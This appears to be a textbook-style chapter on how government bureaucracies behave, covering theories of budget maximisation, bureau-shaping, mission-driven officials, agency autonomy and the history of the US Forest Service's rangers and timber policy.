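| It pays a flat price and hides its demand | 20 | 400 | 10 | 200 |

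Committees sometimes buy by the unit. Miller and Moe cite a dispute over which aircraft should support American ground troops. Congress had a price for each model, such as $4.6 million for a Harrier, and could order as many as it liked. A committee can also collect its own cost data and learn more from competing suppliers' bids. It is harder for a committee to hide its demand from an agency, since past budgets show what legislators were willing to pay and a member who wants a bigger programme may leak further information. However, old budgets are an imperfect guide because the committee's membership and voters' demands change.

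These defences fail if the committee itself wants too much. Suppose the legislature consists of three equal groups that split the cost, so that each pays 20 per unit. If the middle group receives a third of the benefit, it will accept up to 40 units rather than have none. A committee drawn from the group that values the service far more than the middle group does will order all 40, even if it knows the true cost. This is the output Niskanen predicted, but the committee has chosen it knowingly, so Miller and Moe blame the legislature's own organisation.

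Their model can also produce too little government. Suppose most of the benefit goes to the committee's own districts, so the first unit is worth about 75 to the committee, 25 to the middle group and nothing to the others. The middle group will then approve no more than 15 units, although 20 would still be best for the legislature as a whole. If the first unit were worth only 20 to the middle group, it would approve nothing. Officials who want bigger budgets and their committee would both want more but could not get it.

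### Does growth raise officials' pay?

One reason officials might seek bigger budgets is that growth should bring higher salaries. Johnson and Libecap (1994), in *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group*, tested this on a sample of 15,000 American federal white-collar employees in 45 agencies. They estimated how much pay in each agency changed between 1980 and 1985, allowing for differences between employees, and compared this with the agency's growth. Only one of their many tests found a statistically significant link. In that test, an agency that doubled in size raised pay by 4.4 percent relative to one that did not grow, and the link disappeared when they left out the Department of Defense.

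Pay rules explain much of this. Most federal white-collar workers are on a national pay scale, and Congress usually raises the whole scale at once. Seniority counts heavily in promotion, and outsiders can enter at many grades and compete for the new posts that growth creates. Growth in the white-collar workforce as a whole was also not associated with larger raises between 1949 and 1990.

Officials can be self-interested without wanting a larger agency. Federal employees pursued higher pay mostly in other ways. Their unions lobbied Congress, and supervisors reclassified jobs at higher grades than the work justified. Johnson and Libecap estimate that this regrading added 3 percent to a typical salary between 1980 and 1985, beyond the raises Congress had authorised.

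The pay test mostly covers ordinary employees, but Niskanen's theory is about senior officials, who may want a large budget for the power or prestige it brings. Shaw, in *Shaping Bureaucratic Reform Down-Under*, notes that studies have not confirmed the theory's prediction that departments keep gaining staff and money, and that in many countries departments have shrunk. But officials may have wanted growth and been overruled by ministers, so shrinkage is stronger evidence against Niskanen when the officials themselves asked for it.

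Because officials' pay is only weakly linked to their agency's budget, Congress may also have less control over them through appropriations. Johnson and Libecap (1989), in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, conclude that civil service rules insulate most federal employees from changes in their agency's appropriations. If so, a budget cut may hurt the programme and its clients more than the officials whose behaviour Congress wants to change.

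### Better work

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about the money they control. They like innovative work in small offices close to the centre of government, and they would rather advise ministers than manage thousands of clerks. They may therefore try to hand routine services to other bodies, a strategy he called bureau-shaping, even if this leaves them with a much smaller budget.

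Dunleavy (1985), in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, complained that earlier writers had been vague about what officials gain from a budget and had treated every agency as a hierarchy that delivers services itself. He separated four kinds of budget, which an invented welfare ministry can illustrate:

| Budget | What it adds | Amount added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | The ministry's own salaries, rent and other running costs | 100 | 100 |
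| Bureau | Money paid to individuals and firms, such as benefits and contracts | 900 | 1,000 |
| Programme | Money passed to other public bodies to spend | 400 | 1,400 |
| Super-programme | Other bodies' own money that the ministry controls | 200 | 1,600 |

A larger core budget can bring more senior posts and better offices, but extra money for benefits goes to claimants and leaves the ministry's officials with more work. Even when growth would help officials, those who lobby for it do the work themselves, while all their colleagues share the gain. Each also has to consider whether lobbying will change the outcome. Senior officials have the most influence over the budget, but they may have better ways to improve their own jobs.

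How an agency spends its budget depends on its type. A delivery agency, such as a prison service, spends most of its money on its own operations. A regulatory agency does too, but its budget is smaller because the firms it regulates bear much of the cost of its policies. A transfer agency passes most of its money to individuals or firms as benefits or subsidies. A contract agency pays private firms to do the work, and a control agency funds and supervises other public bodies. The incentives Niskanen describes for officials to seek bigger budgets are therefore stronger in a delivery agency than in one that mainly pays money to others.

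British public housing shows how a shrinking programme can improve officials' work. Dunleavy reports that in 1966–67, at the height of the building boom, local authorities' own architects designed about half of the new public dwellings. By 1973 the programme was half the size and they designed 75 percent. In Birmingham, council architects spent the late 1960s drafting and supervising contracts, but by the mid-1970s they were again designing most of their department's housing. These architects did not cause the cuts, but they had less reason to resent them than Niskanen's theory implies.

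### Tests in Britain and New Zealand

Britain's "Next Steps" reform looked like a large-scale test of bureau-shaping. It moved the running of services into separate executive agencies and left smaller departments to concentrate on policy, much as senior officials who preferred policy work would have wanted. In 1987 Margaret Thatcher had received a report concluding that existing attempts to reform the civil service were not working. According to Civil Service World's *One step forward, two steps back?*, the government held the report back until 1988 because an election was approaching.

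But the prime minister also wanted reform, so the new structure alone is not enough to tell whose preferences produced it. For *Bureaucrats, politicians and reform in Whitehall*, Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) interviewed senior civil servants at length. They judged bureau-shaping a significant advance on budget maximisation, though still flawed. Keith Dowding and Oliver James criticised their analysis. Marsh, Richards and Smith (2004) replied in *Understanding and explaining civil service reform* that the critics had ignored the interviews because they defined acceptable data too narrowly. The dispute was partly about how to establish officials' motives.

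A New Zealand reform offers a better comparison, because two departments faced the same proposal and reacted differently. After the 1996 election, the coalition government planned to merge the service that paid welfare benefits, part of the Department of Social Welfare, with the employment service in the Department of Labour. Shaw found that senior officials at Social Welfare had wanted for years to get rid of their operational work and pressed hard for the merger. The department had 5,980 staff in June 1997. After it gave up its benefit, child protection and community funding work, fewer than 200 remained in a new Ministry of Social Policy. The ministry kept almost none of the old welfare budget, and nearly all its remaining money was for its own policy work.

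Labour's officials opposed the merger because they feared that without the employment service their policy staff would lose a good source of information. Labour nevertheless lost 1,294 of its 2,196 staff, so anyone who looked only at the staff numbers might have wrongly concluded that both departments were shaping themselves into policy offices. Ministers made the main decisions, and a coalition party had asked for the merger. The case supports Dunleavy's account of Social Welfare but contradicts his assumption that senior officials generally want to shed work like running the employment service.

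### The mission

Other officials join an agency and stay because they care about its policy. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models how such people come to dominate the expert ranks of government. Its "zealots", much like Downs's, care about policy outcomes, while its "slackers" care only about pay and effort. In the model, the legislature cannot tell them apart in advance.

The model has two terms of office. In the first, the legislature sets a range of permitted policies, and a new official decides whether to become an expert. Becoming an expert takes effort, and much of the expertise, such as knowledge of the agency's procedures and records, is of little use in other jobs. An expert learns how outside events will change the effect of a policy and can adjust for them, while a non-expert has to guess. After the first term, the official can leave for a better-paid job or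 try to stay. The legislature cannot pay a bonus for expertise, but it can allow experts more discretion.

A slacker never acquires expertise and always leaves for the higher pay, but a zealot may learn the job and stay if given discretion over policy. As Gailmard and Patty put it, "discretion is a substitute for money, but only for zealots." In an invented example, learning the job costs a zealot the equivalent of 30, using that knowledge to shape policy is worth 25 a term, and staying for a second term means giving up 10 in pay. Learning is not worthwhile for one term, but over two terms it is worth 50, which exceeds the combined cost of 40. Without discretion, the official could not use the knowledge and would have no reason to acquire it.

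Job security matters for the same reason. If the zealot in the example had only a one-in-four chance of keeping the job, the second term would add less than 4 to the expected gain, too little to justify learning. Learning may also not be worthwhile if zealots are too common. If half of all possible successors were zealots who would become experts themselves, the official could leave for higher pay and have an even chance that the successor would do the work. Staying would then add only 12.5 in policy gains, which wouldn't justify learning even with a secure job.

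Gailmard and Patty find two possible outcomes. Under "clerkship", the legislature allows no discretion, nobody becomes an expert, and officials leave after one term. This suits simple tasks, or an agency whose zealots want something very different from the legislature. Under "politicized competence", the legislature gives experts discretion, and the zealots learn the job and stay. Neither outcome produces neutral experts who carry out whatever the legislature wants, because people with no stake in the policy have no reason to become experts.

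Limits on discretion discouraged research in the earlier example of a cap, and here they also affect who stays. A legislature that removed all room for drift would therefore lose its experts. This assumes the legislature has no other reward to offer. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) show in a later model that well-designed wages and promotion standards can also help separate zealots from slackers, though the right design depends on how much private employers value the expertise.

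### Working, shirking and sabotage

Gailmard and Patty explain why officials acquire expertise, but not how hard they work afterward. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage*, Brehm and Gates studied effort at the federal, state and local levels using surveys, observation, administrative records and computer simulations. Their cases include social workers and police officers, who often work out of a supervisor's sight. An official can work to carry out a policy, shirk by putting in little effort, or sabotage the policy by working against it. Shirking is a form of slack, and sabotage is closer to drift.

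In their 1997 book, Brehm and Gates found that public employees generally worked hard and that supervisors' power to punish them explained little of this effort. The kind of people an agency recruited, the influence of colleagues and the influence of the public they served all mattered more. Many officials thought their job was important and wanted to meet the standards of their profession and peers.

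This is good evidence against the view that officials do as little as they can get away with, but weaker evidence that they do what the legislature wants. An official may work hard for a client or a professional ideal that the legislature did not have in mind. Colleagues who encourage effort could also encourage resistance to a policy they all dislike.

### Which account fits which officials

Niskanen's account is most plausible for the heads of agencies that deliver a service themselves and answer to a committee that wants more of it. Defence is a likely example. Dunleavy (2019), in *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, names defence as a field where top officials may supply too much, and the one link Johnson and Libecap found between agency growth and pay depended on defence. The account fits most rank-and-file federal employees poorly, because their pay barely depends on the size of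 their agency.

Bureau-shaping describes some senior officials in ministries that mainly pass money to others, especially when a reorganisation lets them hand over routine work. It creates a different risk for the legislature, which may get too little of a service because the officials in charge would rather do something else. Dunleavy suggests that top welfare officials may cut budgets too far or let queues form.

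Attachment to the mission best explains why some specialists stay in government for less pay and why some front-line staff work hard with little supervision. Dunleavy adds that some organisations attract only people who believe in their mission. Training can strengthen the attachment, as it did in the US Forest Service. When such officials disagree with the legislature, they may drift furthest from what it intended, because they care about the policy itself.

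## How agencies win autonomy through expertise, reputation and allies

Even officials who believe strongly in a policy can pursue it against the legislature's wishes only if politicians let them. In the smoke-limit model, an agency was safe only where the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on a correction. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter describes another source of freedom. He studied the history of three US government departments from 1862 to 1928, and argues that two of them became so respected and well connected that politicians put up with policies they disliked.

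He calls this autonomy. An agency has it when its officials do what they want and politicians and organised interests defer to them despite preferring something else. An agency is not autonomous in this sense when Congress happens to want the same thing it does.

### How an agency earns deference

In Carpenter's account, an agency starts by building capacity: it recruits talented people, often through its own professional networks, and runs small experimental programmes within the discretion it already has. If the programmes work, the agency gains a reputation for doing something no other body can do. This uniqueness matters because politicians who can easily find an alternative have no reason to defer to the agency for long.

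Career officials build ties with groups that differ in party, class and region. This variety matters as much as the number of groups. A party leader can usually control an agency whose only supporters belong to that party, but has much less control over one backed by an alliance of ranchers, scientists and women's clubs.

In the smoke-limit model, such an alliance can keep an agency from being overruled. An agency that set the limit at 75 was overruled because all three elected actors preferred a lower limit. But the president's ideal point is 60, so the president gains at most 15 points from any bill. If signing a bill would anger the agency's supporters, and the president counts that as a loss of more than 15 points, the president will veto it and the limit will stay at 75.

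### Two departments that succeeded and one that failed

In 1905 Gifford Pinchot, chief forester in the Department of Agriculture, persuaded Congress to transfer the national forest reserves to his department from the Department of the Interior. Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House, had called Pinchot's bureau a "cheat and a fraud" two years earlier, but Pinchot had the support of the Sierra Club, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, western ranchers' organisations and the National Board of Trade. He then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that Congress had not envisaged when it passed the 1905 act.

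A year later Harvey Wiley, the department's chief chemist, won a national food and drug law after a twenty-year campaign. More than a hundred organisations backed him, and he and his colleagues wrote the act. Wiley later used it to prosecute whiskey firms in Cannon's district.

The Post Office had few scientists, but it earned a reputation for protecting public morals by keeping pornography and lotteries out of the mail. Congress at first resisted its plans for new services because the department was running a large deficit. As officials reduced the deficit and gained support from farmers, reformers and the press, Congress became more willing to approve the plans. The department opened savings banks in post offices after 1910, over bankers' objections, and began delivering parcels soon afterward.

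The Department of the Interior seemed better placed than either, because it paid billions of dollars in Civil War pensions to beneficiaries in every state. But it ran the pensions as congressional Republicans and the main veterans' organisation wanted. In 1902 Congress gave it more than $100 million to irrigate the West, with wide discretion over how to spend it. Within about a decade its Reclamation Service had squandered the money, and Congress put every project under outside review.

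Interior's pension work resembled what political scientists later called an iron triangle. An interest group supports a congressional committee's members, the committee funds an agency, and the agency serves the group. This arrangement can protect the agency from outsiders while leaving it dependent on a single client. Hugo Heclo argued in 1978 that scholars had relied too much on this idea, because looser, shifting networks of experts and activists had come to shape many policies.

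### What would count against Carpenter

Carpenter drew on more than 50,000 pages of primary documents and on data about more than 7,000 civil servants. His comparison rules out size as the reason Agriculture and the Post Office gained autonomy, since Agriculture was among the smallest departments and the Post Office was far larger. It also rules out merit hiring, which Congress began in 1883, because Interior did not become autonomous as a result.

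Three departments are a small sample, and a historian who knows which agencies won may too easily conclude that they had better reputations. The theory would be in doubt if agencies with little capacity and few allies regularly got their way, or if capable agencies with varied allies regularly did not. It would also fail if politicians had wanted the disputed policies all along.

To test this last possibility, Whittington and Carpenter ask in *Executive Power in American Institutional Development* whether a change would have happened at the same time and in the same form if officials had not acted on their own initiative. Farm education meets this test fairly well. They report that every Congress between 1908 and 1913 passed bills favouring "institutes", where farmers travelled to hear lectures. The Department of Agriculture preferred to station agents in each county. Seaman Knapp, the department's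 leading advocate of this approach, won over Asbury Lever, who chaired the House agriculture committee, and the law of 1914 adopted the department's plan.

Forestry is a less clear case. President Theodore Roosevelt supported Pinchot, so the bureau had the kind of protector that the spatial model requires, regardless of its reputation. Congress also fought back in 1907 by taking away the president's power to create forest reserves in six western states, though Roosevelt added about 16 million acres to the reserves before he signed the bill. President Taft dismissed Pinchot in 1910, but the fees stayed in place.

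The sharpest dispute is over rural free delivery, which brought mail to farmers who had previously collected it from a local post office. Political appointees ran those offices, which held more patronage jobs than all other departments combined, according to a Richmond Fed history of the service. Samuel Kernell and Michael McDonald argue that Congress replaced the offices with rural delivery for electoral reasons. In competitive districts, Republicans received eleven times as many routes as Democrats. Whittington and Carpenter reply that a Republican president also wanted a Republican House, and that the Post Office had invented the service.

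The two sides also disagree about a delay in the 1890s, when Postmaster General Wilson Bissell refused to run a trial that Congress had funded. Kernell interprets this as Congress pushing a reluctant department. Carpenter (2001), in *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, replies that Congress had offered $10,000 when Bissell's predecessor, John Wanamaker, had asked for $6 million, and that Bissell thought such a small trial was a waste of time. The programme grew fastest after Republicans took control of the presidency and both chambers in 1897. By then the department and Congress wanted much the same thing, so the growth is weak evidence for either view.

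The Post Office also had much less control over its organisation than over its new services. Wilson argues in *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* that its problem was too little power, because communities, members of Congress and interest groups kept it from adopting more efficient methods. Wanamaker wanted to divide the department among 26 regional supervisors, but Congress refused.

### What allies get in return

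Allies may want something in return for their support. *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority by the sociologist Philip Selznick, showed how this can change an agency. Congress created the authority in 1933 as a government corporation outside any department, to develop a poor river valley through flood control, electricity and better farming. Private power companies opposed it, and other federal agencies wanted parts of its work.

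The authority said it would work through local institutions and presented this as grassroots democracy. In practice, it left most of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their extension services. These had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organisation gives outsiders who could threaten it a part in its decision-making.

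The colleges' allies inside the authority then changed its policies. The authority had planned to buy wide strips of land around its reservoirs and keep them publicly owned for conservation, but it cut back these purchases. It helped keep the federal Soil Conservation Service out of the valley and gave little support to the agency that helped poor tenant farmers. Its farm programme largely bypassed the colleges for Black students. In return, influential people in the valley defended the authority in Washington, along with the electricity programme that mattered most to its leaders.

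The Tennessee Valley Authority did not share control of that programme in the same way. Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* describes how the authority built dams with its own staff and used aptitude tests to select even entry-level construction workers. David Lilienthal, its chairman from 1941, wrote a popular book that emphasised local participation and said little about this central control. The book helped him resist attempts to absorb the authority into a cabinet department. The authority therefore had the capacity, reputation and allies that Carpenter describes, though it won some of those allies by sharing control of its farm policy.

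A later history, *Power Plays*, reanalyses Selznick's case and puts more weight on conflicts within the New Deal and on ruthless domination. If that is right, the farm policy may owe more to who won those conflicts than to any new agency's need for local support. Selznick did not think that all co-optation was harmful. In a talk fifty years after the book, reprinted in *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Selznick, 2015), he warned against letting it compromise too many of an organisation's goals.

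### Goal displacement and ageing regulators

The authority's change of farm policy is an example of goal displacement, in which an organisation comes to pursue something other than its original purpose. The sociologist Robert Merton had described a different cause of it in 1940. Officials learn to follow rules because the rules usually serve a purpose, and eventually they follow them even when doing so defeats that purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew over the South Pole with an American expedition. The US government refused him citizenship because the trip had interrupted his five years of continuous residence in the country.

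Case studies have found goal displacement in many settings. In a 1955 book, Peter Blau described a state employment office that counted its staff's interviews. The staff responded by rushing through interviews instead of finding people jobs. *Community Support and Goal Displacement in a Poor Peoples' Cooperative Farm* (Finney and McGranahan, 1972) reports partial goal displacement in an organisation that, like the Tennessee Valley Authority, needed its neighbours' support. But researchers tend to choose cases where something has gone wrong, so these studies are poor evidence of how common the problem is.

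Marver Bernstein argued in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) that regulatory commissions pass through four stages. During gestation, reformers campaign for a law, often for twenty years or more. In its youth the new commission is energetic but inexperienced, and the industry fights it in court. By maturity the public has lost interest, and the commission relies on the industry for information and political support. In old age it mainly protects the industry.

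The claim has not held up well as a general law. Kenneth Meier and John Plumlee tested it on federal regulators in 1978 and found little consistent support. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which had limited competition between airlines since 1938, began to open the market in the late 1970s, although most large airlines objected. Congress then removed most of its powers, and the board closed in 1985. By contrast, the procedures of the early Consumer Product Safety Commission favoured well-organised interests from the start.

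Bernstein had a stronger case about how regulators lose their supporters. An industry keeps watching its regulator after most voters have stopped, but officials can respond by finding new allies. Paul Sabatier reported in 1975 that federal air pollution officials had helped to organise citizens' groups, which then pressed for stricter control.

### A secure domain

If agencies depend on reputation and allies, taking on more work can be dangerous. Wilson objected that Niskanen's budget theory ignored what each agency does and who controls it. Even the US Army, often cited as a bureaucracy nobody could restrain, shrank from 217 manoeuvre battalions in 1969 to 138 in 1972.

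In his later book *Bureaucracy* (1989), Wilson argued that agency heads often care more about autonomy than growth. By autonomy he meant having a task that clearly belongs to their agency, with few rivals and few constraints. Such leaders welcome more money for that task but are wary of work that would divide their supporters, require them to share control or damage their reputation. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, kept the Federal Bureau of Investigation out of drug enforcement for decades, partly because he feared drug money would corrupt his agents.

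Larger budgets for an agency's main task fit both Wilson's theory and Niskanen's, so the best evidence comes from agencies that refuse or give up work. Carpenter reports that the Interstate Commerce Commission asked Congress every year from 1926 to 1928 to relieve it of planning railroad mergers. The Tennessee Valley Authority set up parks and libraries and deliberately handed them over to others, but fought to keep its dams. These cases fit Wilson's theory better, though they don't show that most agencies would make the same choice.

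### How agencies lose autonomy

Allies can also turn against an agency. The Department of Agriculture's county agents helped create the Farm Bureau, and department officials sat on its board in the early years. In 1938 the department expanded its planning work. In *Democratic Planning in Agricultural Policy*, Gilbert (1996) recounts that the Farm Bureau and other groups of wealthier farmers saw the planners as a threat to their own control of farm policy. Congress refused to fund the planning work, which had ended by mid-1942.

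An agency may also keep its independence after it has lost the skills that earned it. By the 1970s, according to Asterisk, the Tennessee Valley Authority had weaker engineers and poor documentation, but it still prided itself on improvising. All its nuclear reactors ran far over budget and had serious safety violations. Welton (2025) describes the authority's current accountability as an incoherent mix of corporate governance and presidential control.

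Since 2025, the main threat to agencies' capacity has come from the president. In March 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services announced about 10,000 job cuts, including 3,500 at the Food and Drug Administration, the successor to Wiley's bureau. The department said it would spare inspectors and product reviewers. The journal *Science* reported in January 2026 that more than 10,000 federal employees with doctorates in science, health and related fields had left during 2025. Agencies may need years to train their replacements.

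Outside support seems to have made some difference to how agencies fared under the second Trump administration. The administration closed the US Agency for International Development in 2025 and moved its remaining programmes to the State Department. Most of the people that agency served lived abroad and could not vote in American elections. The administration also proposed cutting the budget of the National Institutes of Health by about 40 percent, but in early 2026 Congress gave the institutes a small increase instead. They fund medical research across the country and have supporters in both parties.

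The comparison is imperfect because presidents have more authority over foreign policy. Carpenter left the State Department and the military out of his study for that reason. The institutes' allies also protected their budget better than their staff. Cutting the budget required an act of Congress, and members who voted for it would have had to answer to universities and patients. The administration could dismiss employees or press them to leave without a vote in Congress.

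## Training and field discretion in the US Forest Service

The models described so far treat an agency as a single actor with one set of preferences. But agency heads must also delegate, often to distant staff with their own views. The best-known study of how an agency controls its staff is about the Forest Service, the bureau that Pinchot built.

In the 1950s the political scientist Herbert Kaufman studied five forest rangers in different parts of the United States. Each ran a district, the lowest level of the service, under a forest supervisor, a regional forester and the chief in Washington. Rangers sold timber, issued grazing permits and fought fires. They lived among the loggers and ranchers who wanted the timber and permits, and their superiors seldom saw them, so the service had good reason to fear that they would side with their neighbours. But Kaufman found in *The Forest Ranger*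 (1960) that they kept closely to central policy. Apple (1997) recounts in *Changing Social and Legal Forces Affecting the Management of National Forests* that the rangers felt they had a great deal of discretion, yet their superiors generally approved of how they used it.

### How headquarters controlled the rangers

The service made many decisions before a ranger faced them. In a chapter called *Procedural Devices for Preforming Decisions*, Kaufman explains that headquarters anticipated events in the field, sorted them into categories and prescribed steps for each. The ranger only had to work out which category a case belonged to. *When a Career Public Servant Sues the Agency He Loves* (O'Leary 2009) describes one such rule from the service's 1970s manual, which required the regional forester's advance approval for off-road vehicle trails wherever the slope exceeded 15 percent. A ranger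 measured the slope and sent plans for steeper trails to the regional forester, without having to weigh erosion against recreation.

Superiors had other ways to check whether rangers had followed the manual. Rangers filed reports and kept official diaries of their work, which inspectors could compare with the condition of the district. But the US Forest Service's *Outline Used for Forest Inspections*, an early guide, states that many supervisors visited their districts haphazardly and with no definite purpose. Members of the public could also appeal a ranger's decision, which brought it to a superior's attention.

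The service moved rangers often, partly to give them experience and partly to keep them from becoming too attached to one community. Kaufman noticed that the service also became the one constant in life for someone who changed towns every few years. A ranger who bent the rules also had to expect that a successor would see the results.

These checks mattered less because most rangers already wanted to do what the service asked. Pinchot had recruited like-minded graduates of the Yale forestry school, and the service went on hiring foresters, training them further and promoting from within. According to the Forest History Society (2018), administrators also regarded wives who declined to help with the work as disloyal, and rangers whose wives did not cooperate tended not to stay long. Kaufman called the result "voluntary conformity". In the earlier example of a legislature and a biased agency,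 the manual corresponds to the cap on policy, and training reduces the difference in preferences that makes the cap necessary.

Kaufman's evidence cannot show how much each device contributed, because all five rangers were subject to all of them at once. The devices also may not be enough by themselves. In *Questioning Kaufman*, Fleischman (2017) compares the Forest Service of the 1950s with today's agency and with India's forest departments, which have similar structures but poorer results. He attributes the difference to politics, including how far the public agrees on what forests are for, most of which Kaufman had left out. Kaufman (2017) replied in *Let's Look Again* that he had discussed political pressure on rangers, and that he had aimed to explain how policy became action in the field, not to judge the policy.

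### Loyalty to the service

The rangers Kaufman studied faithfully carried out their chief's policy, but how well this served Congress depended on what the chief wanted. Suppose policy is measured on a scale, a law calls for 40, and five rangers left to themselves would choose 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. Their choices differ from the law by 12 on average. If training and inspection bring all five to the chief's policy, and the chief wants 40, every district follows the law exactly. If the chief wants 60, every district is off by 20, and Congress would have been better off with less disciplined rangers.

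Kaufman warned of a related danger, "the hazards of managerial success", in which an agency whose members agree so thoroughly may have difficulty adapting when the public comes to want something else. The political scientist Ben Twight went further in a 1983 book. According to Mohai's (1995) summary in *The Forest Service Since the National Forest Management Act*, Twight argued that training and promotion taught foresters to value nature for its usefulness to people, to put timber above the forest's other uses, and to cut no more each year than would grow back. In Twight's view, the service would rather lose political ground than compromise these beliefs. In a 1988 survey of district rangers, Twight and Fremont Lyden found strong commitment to the organisation and little sign of divided loyalty to the groups that used the forests.

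A survey of attitudes does not show what rangers would do under pressure, and some foresters did put other loyalties first. Claude Ferguson, a former forest supervisor in Indiana, opposed his successor's plan for off-road vehicle trails in the Hoosier National Forest. Public comments ran 20 to 1 against the plan. O'Leary recounts that Ferguson secretly helped a conservation group draft an appeal, then gave evidence for its lawsuit against his own agency. A federal court halted the trails in October 1974. Much of this account comes from Ferguson himself. He objected as a forester, arguing that the trails damaged land the government had bought to protect streams. He also said that builders had ignored the manual's rule on steep slopes, so his own supervisor had not followed the manual.

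### Timber comes first

Before the Second World War, the national forests supplied relatively little timber. Demand rose during the war and the housing boom that followed, and the Forest Service responded with larger timber sales and more clear-cutting, in which loggers remove nearly all the trees from an area at once.

| Fiscal year | Timber cut in national forests, billion board feet |
|---|---|
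| 1940 | 1.7 |
| 1950 | 3.5 |
| 1960 | 9.4 |
| 1970 | 11.5 |
| 1987 (peak) | 12.7 |
| 1990 | 10.5 |
| 1995 | 3.9 |
| 2000 | 2.5 |

The foresters' beliefs only partly explain the timber sales, because Congress also paid for them. Koontz and Jenkins, in *Professionalism versus Politics*, describe what amounts to an iron triangle of the service, the timber industry and the congressional appropriations committees. Timber towns also supported the sales, which brought jobs and, under a 1908 law, gave a quarter of the revenue to the states for local roads and schools. Foresters considered timber production good professional practice, so they felt no conflict between their training and the politics.

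The Multiple-Use Sustained-Yield Act of 1960 did little to limit the Forest Service's discretion. It directed the service to manage the forests for outdoor recreation, grazing, timber, water, and wildlife and fish, but did not rank these purposes. The service could hardly drift from a law that let it choose among them. In 1979 a federal appeals court remarked that the act's language seemed to "breathe discretion at every pore". The service's own professionals had written much of the act. Reich (1962) complained in *The Public and the Nation's Forests* that small professional groups were making bitterly controversial choices about public land with little or no outside check.

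### Monongahela and the planning law

The older Organic Act of 1897 was stricter. It allowed the government to sell only "dead, matured, or large growth" trees, and required someone to mark them before they were cut. In the Monongahela National Forest in West Virginia, the Forest Service was selling whole stands for clear-cutting, including unmarked young trees. The Izaak Walton League, a conservation group, sued, and in 1975 a federal appeals court ruled these sales illegal. The court added that Congress would have to change the 1897 law if it no longer suited modern forestry.

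This case fits the definition of bureaucratic drift fairly clearly, because the service departed from what Congress wrote in 1897, for reasons its foresters believed in. But later Congresses liked the direction it took. They funded the sales year after year, and when the court stopped the sales, Congress repealed the provision.

The National Forest Management Act of 1976 permitted clear-cutting within limits. It also required the Forest Service to provide for a diversity of plants and animals, and to have a team from several disciplines draw up a plan for every forest with public participation. Congress was now using the kind of procedural control that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast describe. The act gave environmental groups a part in decisions that foresters had largely made alone, and grounds to sue if the service ignored them.

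### New professions and the fall in harvests

Foresters could not do all the work required by the 1976 act and the environmental laws before it, so the service hired wildlife biologists, hydrologists and landscape architects. By 1981, according to Koontz and Jenkins, specialists in growing timber were a minority of its professionals. The newcomers had not attended the same schools as the foresters. Apple cites surveys in which newly hired biologists were more troubled than new foresters by conflict between loyalty to their profession and loyalty to the agency. When biologists challenged a decision, colleagues sometimes took it as disloyalty.

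The new staff also had little formal power. Only about one employee in 35 held a "line" post with authority to make policy, such as ranger or forest supervisor, and foresters were more likely to hold one. The table suggests that the new staff had little effect by themselves. Harvests peaked in 1987, eleven years after the planning law.

The courts forced the change. Lawsuits against the service had risen sevenfold in fifteen years, and the most important concerned the northern spotted owl, which lives in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest. In 1989 a court halted timber sales across millions of acres of its habitat. Congress responded with a one-year law that let many sales go ahead. In 1991 a federal judge in Seattle blocked sales again because the service had no adequate plan for the owl. He relied on a regulation the department itself had written under the 1976 act, which required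 the service to keep viable populations of native animals in its forests. By 1995 the harvest had fallen by more than two thirds from its peak.

The judge attributed the violations to "higher authorities in the executive branch", not to the rangers or the scientists. If he was right, a loyal field staff had been carrying out an illegal policy, which is the danger in the example of the five rangers. An admiring history from the Forest History Society (2017) concludes that the service "has always found a way to obey the law", but the Monongahela and owl cases are hard to reconcile with that claim.

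The new professions still mattered, because judges needed evidence about owls to assess the service's plans. Jack Ward Thomas, a biologist in the service's research branch, led the team that wrote an influential 1990 report on protecting the bird, and he became chief in 1993. Foresters were changing as well. Brown and Harris (1992), in *The U.S. Forest Service*, discuss a statement in which forest supervisors from one western region acknowledged that the agency had not kept up with what the public wanted. Earlier researchers had thought such dissent unlikely.

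### What decides a forest plan?

Several scholars have revisited Kaufman's findings. Christopher Leman interviewed the rangers who ran the same five districts in 1981 and 1982. Tipple and Wellman (1991), in *Herbert Kaufman's Forest Ranger Thirty Years Later*, argue that environmental laws and public involvement had opened up the relatively closed service of the 1950s. The service had once stressed efficiency and economy, but now it also had to respond to the public and represent it. Rangers who used to explain decisions to local people now had to negotiate with them. Tipple and Wellman interpret how the job changed but do not measure whether rangers still followed central policy.

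Paul Sabatier, John Loomis and Catherine McCarthy came closer to a test in 1995 by comparing four explanations for the service's planning decisions: control from above, professional norms, local constituencies and the wish for a larger budget. If Washington were in control, a forest's plan should follow the targets it received from above. If professional norms were decisive, forests whose staff held similar values should produce similar plans, whoever lived nearby. If local groups were decisive, the plans should favour timber where the industry was strong and recreation where its opponents were. If the service mainly wanted a larger budget, the plans should favour whatever activity brought in the most money. Timber sales had long been attractive because the service could keep part of the proceeds for work in the forest.

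According to Apple, the three authors concluded that local coalitions favouring amenities such as recreation and wildlife influenced plans more than Congress or the national office did. The evidence for the influence of budgets was weaker, and legal scholars still disagree about how much budgets matter. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2005) quotes a 1998 article that gives budgetary incentives "an enormous role" in the service's decisions. It also cites Michael Soules, who drew on Sabatier and colleagues to argue that environmental organisations and a preference for the status quo matter more.

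This looks like the local influence that transfers and inspections were supposed to prevent, but Congress had required public participation in 1976, so it does not necessarily mean that Congress had lost control of the service. The result also has two weaknesses as a measure of who controls the forests. Groups that care about scenery tend to be strongest where the scenery is good, so a plan may reflect the land itself as well as lobbying. The timber figure in a plan was also a maximum, and Washington could still use the budget and annual targets to influence how much timber the service sold each year.

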